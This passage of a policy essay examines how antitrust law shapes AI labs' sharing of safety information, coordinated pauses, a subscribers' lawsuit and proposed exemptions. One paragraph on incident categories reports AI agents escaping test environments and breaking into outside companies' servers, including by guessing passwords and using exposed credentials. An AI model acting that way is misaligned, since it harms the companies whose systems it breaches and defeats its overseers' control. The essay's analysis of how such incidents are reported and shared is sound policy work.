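**Immunity.** No law gives AI labs general immunity for sharing safety information. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information for cybersecurity purposes. The Act applies to companies in any industry and may cover some of the software vulnerabilities that Forum members share. According to Just Security, it does not cover the current set of AI risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

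**Full membership.** INPO includes every company that runs a commercial reactor, and ASIAS covers nearly all airline operations. The Forum does not include the Chinese labs, which are only months behind, or SpaceXAI, although Musk publicly welcomed Amodei's call for restraint. In antitrust terms, full membership leaves no competitor outside to complain of exclusion, but it also gives the body more power to restrain the market.

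**Agreed incident categories.** California's law defines four kinds of critical incident, mostly disasters rather than near misses. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Such a definition can leave out a lot, as recent incidents show. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations during evaluations, and Gemini broke into three companies' systems using guessed passwords and exposed credentials. A Meta model breached an outside service because of a mistake in the test's setup. Nobody seems to have been hurt, so some of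 these incidents may fall outside California's categories. A safety pool should collect incidents like these, since four companies had similar accidents and could have compared how their test environments failed.

Of the four industries, the chemical industry most resembles the AI labs. Its companies compete for customers and have no immunity, confidentiality law or officials in their safety pool. Their incident database has run for more than two decades without a well-known antitrust suit, so the labs do not need all eight conditions to share accident reports. But the database is small, and its members decide what to put in it.

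### Agreeing to slow down

Amodei's proposal goes further than sharing data. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed scheme for a coordinated pause, in which a lab whose model failed a safety test would warn the others and all of them would stop similar work. The test and the warning are ordinary safety information, like an airline's hazard report, but the requirement that the other labs stop too creates the serious antitrust problem.

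Felstead compares three versions of the scheme. In one, each lab decides for itself whether to pause. The legal risk is small, but a lab that pauses alone lets its competitors overtake it. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every lab to pause for six months, but no lab did.

Under the second version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when everyone must pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output. Separate contracts do not remove the antitrust risk entirely, because courts have found conspiracies among competitors who each dealt only with a common intermediary but knew the others were doing the same.

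The third version, a direct agreement to pause, carries the most legal risk. To trust one another, the labs would need firm commitments, a way to verify them and penalties for cheating, all of which would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement.

The four industries offer almost no precedent for such a pause. INPO presses individual utilities to fix their plants, but does not organise its members to shut down their reactors together. The FAA can ground an aircraft with a dangerous defect, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, so the airlines do not have to agree among themselves. Hospital peer review can stop a dangerous doctor from working at one hospital, but it does not limit how many patients competing hospitals treat. The nearest equivalent is the FAA's meetings on congested airports, where each airline makes its offer to cut flights to the agency rather than to its rivals.

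The carmakers allegedly agreed to delay a safety device, whereas the labs would be delaying a product because it might be dangerous. That difference makes the labs' case more sympathetic, but it may not make such an agreement lawful, since the engineers who forbade competitive bidding also said they were protecting the public.

Some proposals fall between sharing information and slowing development. Just Security discusses a plan to make distillation harder by initially limiting access to a new model to trusted customers. This would work only if every lab with a comparable model did the same, since Chinese labs could otherwise copy whichever one was widely available. Labs might also want to give the government more than 30 days to review a model, but fear losing sales to a competitor that allowed only 30. An agreement among the labs to limit access or lengthen reviews could look like an output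 restriction. For reviews, the government could avoid much of this problem by asking each lab separately for more time.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. They are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

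*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint dates most of the alleged coordination to September 12, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption.

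The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs present both remarks as evidence that the companies knew about the antitrust risk.

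The suit has a plausible basis but serious gaps. Competitors can reach an illegal agreement in public, as the Justice Department alleged airlines did by negotiating through published fares. But those proposed fares had amounts and dates, while the executives' statements, as reported, did not settle how much each company would slow down, when it would start or who would check, so a court might regard them as general support for a slowdown. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, and each new model the companies release makes a slowdown harder to prove.

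The court does not appear to have ruled on any part of the case by early December 2026, but the suit may influence the labs before any ruling. If asking for a waiver can become evidence of guilt, company lawyers have a reason to discourage executives from discussing antitrust uncertainty in public, which is the normal way to ask the government to resolve it. However, the reported allegations concern the pace of development, not the exchange of jailbreaks or accident reports.

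### Antitrust law or rivalry

Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central reason that AI developers do not cooperate more on safety. Employees of some leading labs often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are worried about it. This worry can prevent an exchange that a court would have allowed. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a competitor's model may need to call that competitor within hours, but a lawyer may need much longer to review the facts. A business review letter can take months. The 1993 law that limits damages for joint ventures requires a written agreement, which researchers who just want to compare findings will not have.

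This account deserves some caution. It comes from people who had developed their own legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised on a bill to exempt some AI safety cooperation. Off-the-record remarks are hard to check, and an employee may find it easier to blame the lawyers than to admit that the company wants to keep its methods secret. But company lawyers do have a reason to be too careful, since they are likely to be blamed for a lawsuit but not for an accident that sharing might have prevented.

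Other lawyers think the labs already have considerable freedom. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Just Security itself accepts that existing law presumably permits some sharing of information about AI risks. There is also an official precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. They had found that some companies were reluctant to share it because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. Congress passed the cybersecurity law a year later to remove the remaining doubt, although it may not have changed much about what was legal.

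Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But a company could well want an exemption for selfish reasons and still have a real legal problem. Even a company that needs legal protection to agree on a slowdown does not necessarily need it to report an accident.

The labs' behaviour partly supports both explanations. Antitrust law applies equally to all of them, so it does not readily explain why six companies belong to the Forum and SpaceXAI does not. It also did not prevent members from exchanging jailbreaks, or three of them from discussing a standards body for weeks. Rivalry probably better explains what they keep to themselves in these areas, especially training methods that would improve a competitor's product.

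The labs' response to distillation is the best evidence that antitrust fear matters. All the American labs lose when a foreign competitor copies their models, so each has a commercial reason to help the others stop it. Yet Meserole said that members had not discussed how to do this. Labs may also be reluctant to reveal their detection methods or how much copying they missed, but rivalry alone does not easily explain why they avoided the subject altogether.

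Fear of antitrust law therefore seems most important where labs would have to act together to refuse customers or delay releases, and there the fear is justified. It is a much weaker explanation for why labs don't share accident reports. A lab whose model broke into another company's servers has a more immediate legal worry, because a frank account could help that company sue. An antitrust exemption would not remove that risk, but a legal privilege like the one hospitals have might.

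## Proposals to give AI labs the missing protections

The most ambitious proposal in Congress would exempt some AI safety cooperation from antitrust law, including agreements to slow down. Other proposals would have a state supervise the cooperation or have the federal antitrust agencies explain which kinds they would tolerate. None of them would give labs a legal privilege like the one that protects hospitals' error reports.

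### What the July 2026 bill would allow

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026, as S. 5105. Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, H.R. 9914. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk:

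- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public safety.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, contain it or shut it down.
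- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these.
- Somebody gains unauthorised access to AI, either creating such a risk or acting for one of the four countries.

The bill applies if AI could cause such harm, so it covers near misses as well as disasters. The fourth category would probably cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which California's reporting law may not. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would not fit any of the six categories, so labs that wanted to compare such cases would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

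The bill would let companies exchange information about a covered risk, as well as "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. One lab could lend engineers to another, much as nuclear utilities lend staff to INPO. This part of the bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts similar exchanges about cyber threats.

The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, although an insubstantial part of the activity could have another purpose. A company that received information would also have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. Sharing a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon would easily meet these conditions, because a rival can do little with it except fix the flaw. Sharing a training method that makes models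 both safer and more useful would be much harder to defend. The exemption would work best for warnings, which labs often have a commercial reason to share anyway, and less well for the remedies they prefer to keep secret.

The protection for exchanges does not cover price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Labs trying to stop distillation could compare suspicious accounts, but if they agreed to cut off the same customers, a court might call that a boycott. To protect such an agreement, they would probably have to rely on the bill's separate exemption for agreements that limit the use of AI.

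### Delay after notice to the Justice Department

Under that separate exemption, companies could agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI if their only purpose was to reduce covered risks. Before starting, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply or approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. A coordinated pause could therefore be legal if the labs could prove its purpose.

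The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the pause. But if the labs had proved their good faith and purpose, the Attorney General would have to show that the pause was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Officials might argue, for example, that it would help Chinese labs take the lead. As the bill is worded, even severe harm to competition would not be enough.

Congress was more cautious with the airlines. Its rules for cutting flights at congested airports have airlines make their offers to the FAA instead of to one another, and those offers are public. Under the bill, labs would choose the restrictions themselves and negotiate them directly with one another. The government would have to keep their notice of an agreement confidential, so customers might never learn that the agreement had delayed a new model. Confidentiality makes sense if a notice describes a flaw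 that attackers could exploit, but a public summary would often be possible.

### A harder defense than the doctors have

The peer-review statute and the bill both protect competitors who restrict competition for the sake of safety. Under the statute, courts presume that hospital reviewers qualify for immunity, but under the bill, AI companies would have the burden of showing that they probably acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill requires.

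AI companies' motives would be central to the exemption, whereas reviewers' motives hardly matter under the peer-review statute. An executive's email welcoming a pause because it would save billions on computing could defeat the exemption. Judges also find it hard to settle disputes about motive without a trial.

AI companies that met this burden would get broader protection than hospital reviewers, who can still face an injunction. The bill would make the companies' conduct lawful under the antitrust laws, so a customer could get neither damages nor an injunction.

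The heavier burden seems right for a slowdown, which could save every participant money at its customers' expense. It fits less well with the bill's other aim of reassuring company lawyers when a researcher wants to warn a competitor about a flaw, because they would know that the company might have to prove its purpose years later. But the evidence would usually be strong, since a message containing a jailbreak and a suggested fix has an obvious safety purpose.

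The bill does not cover past conduct, so it would probably not help the four companies that subscribers have sued over an alleged slowdown. The peer-review statute likewise came too late to help the doctors in Astoria.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense policy bill. Congress regards that bill as essential, so measures attached to it have a better chance of passing than standalone ones. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The exemption apparently did not survive later negotiations.

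The separate bill has made little visible progress. In late July, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed one Senate cosponsor and no action after the bill's introduction. Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December.

### Supervision by a state

Labs may be able to get antitrust protection without Congress. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. State-action immunity supports this in principle, but only if the state actively supervises the companies, as Oregon failed to do with the Astoria doctors.

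State officials would therefore have to review each agreement that restricted competition and be able to veto it; a law in favour of AI safety would not be enough. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical AI incidents, but that is not supervision in this sense. Officials might have to judge whether a two-month pause in training new models would reduce the risk of a biological attack. The labs employ many of the people best qualified to make such judgements, and the Supreme Court's ruling against North Carolina's dental board means that a state could not simply put them in charge.

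State supervision would work better for a pause than for everyday information sharing. Officials could spend weeks studying one proposed pause, but they could not review every call between researchers. They would rarely need to, because exchanging accident reports does not normally restrict competition.

Because the labs sell nationwide, a slowdown approved by California would mean that customers in every other state got new models later too. Other states might sue under their own antitrust laws, which California cannot waive. Congress could also override the scheme. The law professor Zephyr Teachout writes in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) that AI companies have asked for federal preemption of state laws. If they got it, they could lose the state supervision that this kind of immunity depends on.

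### Business review letters and new guidelines

An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, suggests that a coalition of AI companies could seek a business review letter from the Justice Department. The Department could require the coalition to limit its information sharing to security risks and to keep its best practices from becoming a barrier to other companies. The Department can also act quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it issued several letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines.

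The Department's 2012 letter to the STARS Alliance is a closer precedent in one way, because those nuclear operators also wanted to share operating experience. But the Department accepted their plan mainly because most of them did not compete. AI labs do compete, so the Department would have to rely on limits on what they share, such as allowing accident reports and jailbreaks but not prices, costs or release dates. The labs could strengthen their request by having an independent body hold and de-identify the reports, as MITRE does for the airlines.

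A letter would state only the Department's current intentions, and its public comments have not been very reassuring. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, Omeed Assefi declined to discuss a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. He did say that the Department monitors the subject, which a cautious company lawyer could easily take as a warning.

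New federal guidelines would help more companies than a letter, which covers only the plan the Department has reviewed. In December 2024, the Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, arguing that the guidelines risked creating safe harbours with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes". The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, replies that the safe harbours described collaborations so unlikely to harm competition that the agencies would presume them lawful, and never gave anyone immunity.

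On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, wants clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center asked the agencies in a published comment to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research are good for competition if they keep to a reasonable scope, such as research, testing and validation.

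State attorneys general oppose fixed safe harbours for information sharing and want the federal agencies to consider each exchange as a whole, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Their opposition matters because states can bring their own antitrust suits, regardless of federal guidelines.

As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines or any guidance specific to AI safety. Restoring the old rules would not help the leading labs much. The general safe harbour in the 2000 guidelines covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and the largest labs together would almost certainly exceed that share. The older healthcare safe harbour required data to be more than three months old, but a lab needs to hear about a new jailbreak within days. Guidance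 would be more useful if it named subjects that labs could safely discuss, such as how a safeguard failed, instead of relying on market shares or the age of the data.

The table compares the four proposals with the closest arrangement in the older industries.

| Proposal | Closest arrangement | What it would supply | What labs would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 bill | Immunity for hospital peer review | Antitrust immunity and a common list of risks | Privilege, an independent holder of data, a licensing regulator |
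| State supervision | The active supervision that Oregon did not provide | Immunity from federal antitrust law, with officials reviewing agreements | Privilege, an independent holder of data, protection from other states' laws |
| A business review letter | The STARS Alliance's letter | Some assurance from the Justice Department about one plan | Immunity, privilege, a licensing regulator |
| New federal guidelines | The old safe harbour for healthcare data | Some assurance from both federal agencies for all companies | Immunity, privilege, an independent holder of data |

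No proposal would require every lab to join a data pool or contribute to one. The bill's list of risks defines what labs may discuss but, unlike INPO's incident categories, does not define what they must report. Smaller developers could use the bill's exemption without joining the Frontier Model Forum, but they would still have to persuade the larger labs to share information with them.

### The argument over an exemption

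The bill's sponsors present it mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes supporters ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI. Google is the only frontier lab quoted. Its vice president for government affairs, John Connell, said the bill would give the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working together on standards and benchmarks.

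Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This argument should appeal even to people who think labs exaggerate their fear of antitrust law. If Congress removed the antitrust risk and labs still kept accident reports to themselves, it would be much clearer that the obstacle was rivalry or fear of other lawsuits.

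The press release discusses shared threat information and coordinated defenses at length, but does not mention that the bill would also let companies agree to delay development. That provision has since become more controversial. According to Law360, AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the companies' sincerity. His doubts could affect new guidelines as well as the bill, since the FTC would normally issue such guidelines jointly with the Justice Department.

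The administration's charge of "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. A pause that bound only the leading labs would instead let competitors catch up. The charge makes more sense if the leaders agreed on expensive safety standards and the government then imposed them on smaller companies. A pause could also benefit the leaders without protecting them from anyone, because each spends heavily to avoid falling behind the others and all of them could spend less if they agreed to slow down. The bill's exclusive-purpose test is meant to exclude agreements made for that reason, but a court would have to decide whether the companies agreed to a pause partly to save money or the savings were only a side benefit.

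Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington provides better leadership. Teachout objects more fundamentally, arguing that the companies are announcing plans to build illegally dangerous products while asking for immunity from the laws against collusion. On this view, a company that thinks its next model could cause mass destruction already has a duty not to build it, and does not need its competitors' agreement to hold back. Labs would reply that stopping alone lets less careful competitors overtake them, but that is a better argument for a law binding every lab than for a private agreement that some can refuse to join.

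Antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November mostly opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. At least one would accept an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without clear rules would be a slippery slope.

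The Chamber asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers do not show how the experts would view an exemption limited to accident reports and jailbreaks. Congress could avoid the most serious objections by passing the bill's protection for exchanges without its protection for delays. However, Just Security argues that labs also need to coordinate release timing to combat distillation and give the government longer to test new models.

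One expert who preferred guidance worried that Congress might write rules that technology would make obsolete or that reflected short-term politics. The expert thought guidance carried similar but less acute risks, because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. That flexibility is a drawback for companies deciding whether to build a data pool that may take years to become useful. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them, and two years later companies are still waiting for new ones.
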